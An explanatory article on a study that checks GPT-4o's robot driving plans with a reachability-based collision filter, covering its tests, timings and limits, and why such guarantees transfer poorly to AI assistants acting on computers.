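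The team tested a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, among blocks and in a furnished house. They also drove a real JetRacer, a model car, past several boxes to a target. They report no collisions but don't say how many runs they did. When GPT-4o worked with a simpler filter that looked only one step ahead, the robot collided in some cases. That filter also had to keep the robot 0.5 metres from obstacles, while the reachability check had to keep it only 0.1 metres away.

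Each check took between 0.04 seconds (three obstacles and three planned steps) and 0.22 seconds (five obstacles and ten steps). The language model was slower because OpenAI's usage limits allowed at most about 1.5 plans per second.

The guarantee covers only collisions. Hafez and colleagues found that GPT-4o was sensitive to prompt wording and sometimes failed to plan successfully. They also had to ask for a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second, because otherwise the model tended to answer with zero. A robot that never moves satisfies the guarantee, and so does one that misunderstands the request and drives to the wrong room without hitting anything. The proof also assumes that obstacles don't move, that the robot senses all of them instantly, and that it can always brake to a stop within a known number of steps.

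Language models also carry out plans on computers, where they edit files, send messages and buy things. The method doesn't transfer easily to these tasks. A wheeled robot's state is a handful of numbers, and a small change in a command causes a small change in where it goes. The state of an office computer includes the contents of every file, and may have to include what other people will do after reading a message. One extra space in a delete command can remove everything instead of just a temporary folder. No useful Lipschitz constant exists for such a system, so data about some commands gives no guarantee about similar ones. Most importantly, the robot can always stop safely, but stopping doesn't let an assistant take back an email it has already sent.

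For narrow software tasks, engineers can write a model by hand, listing the possible states, the actions, and the states each action can lead to. A model checker can then explore every sequence of actions. Suppose an assistant has a budget of 500 dollars and the payment system rejects any order above 100. A simple analysis proves that five orders can't exceed the budget, and that a sixth needs a check on how much is left. The analysis works because the payment system enforces the limits and the state that matters is a single number. It can't show whether the assistant ordered the right things, because the model doesn't contain that information.
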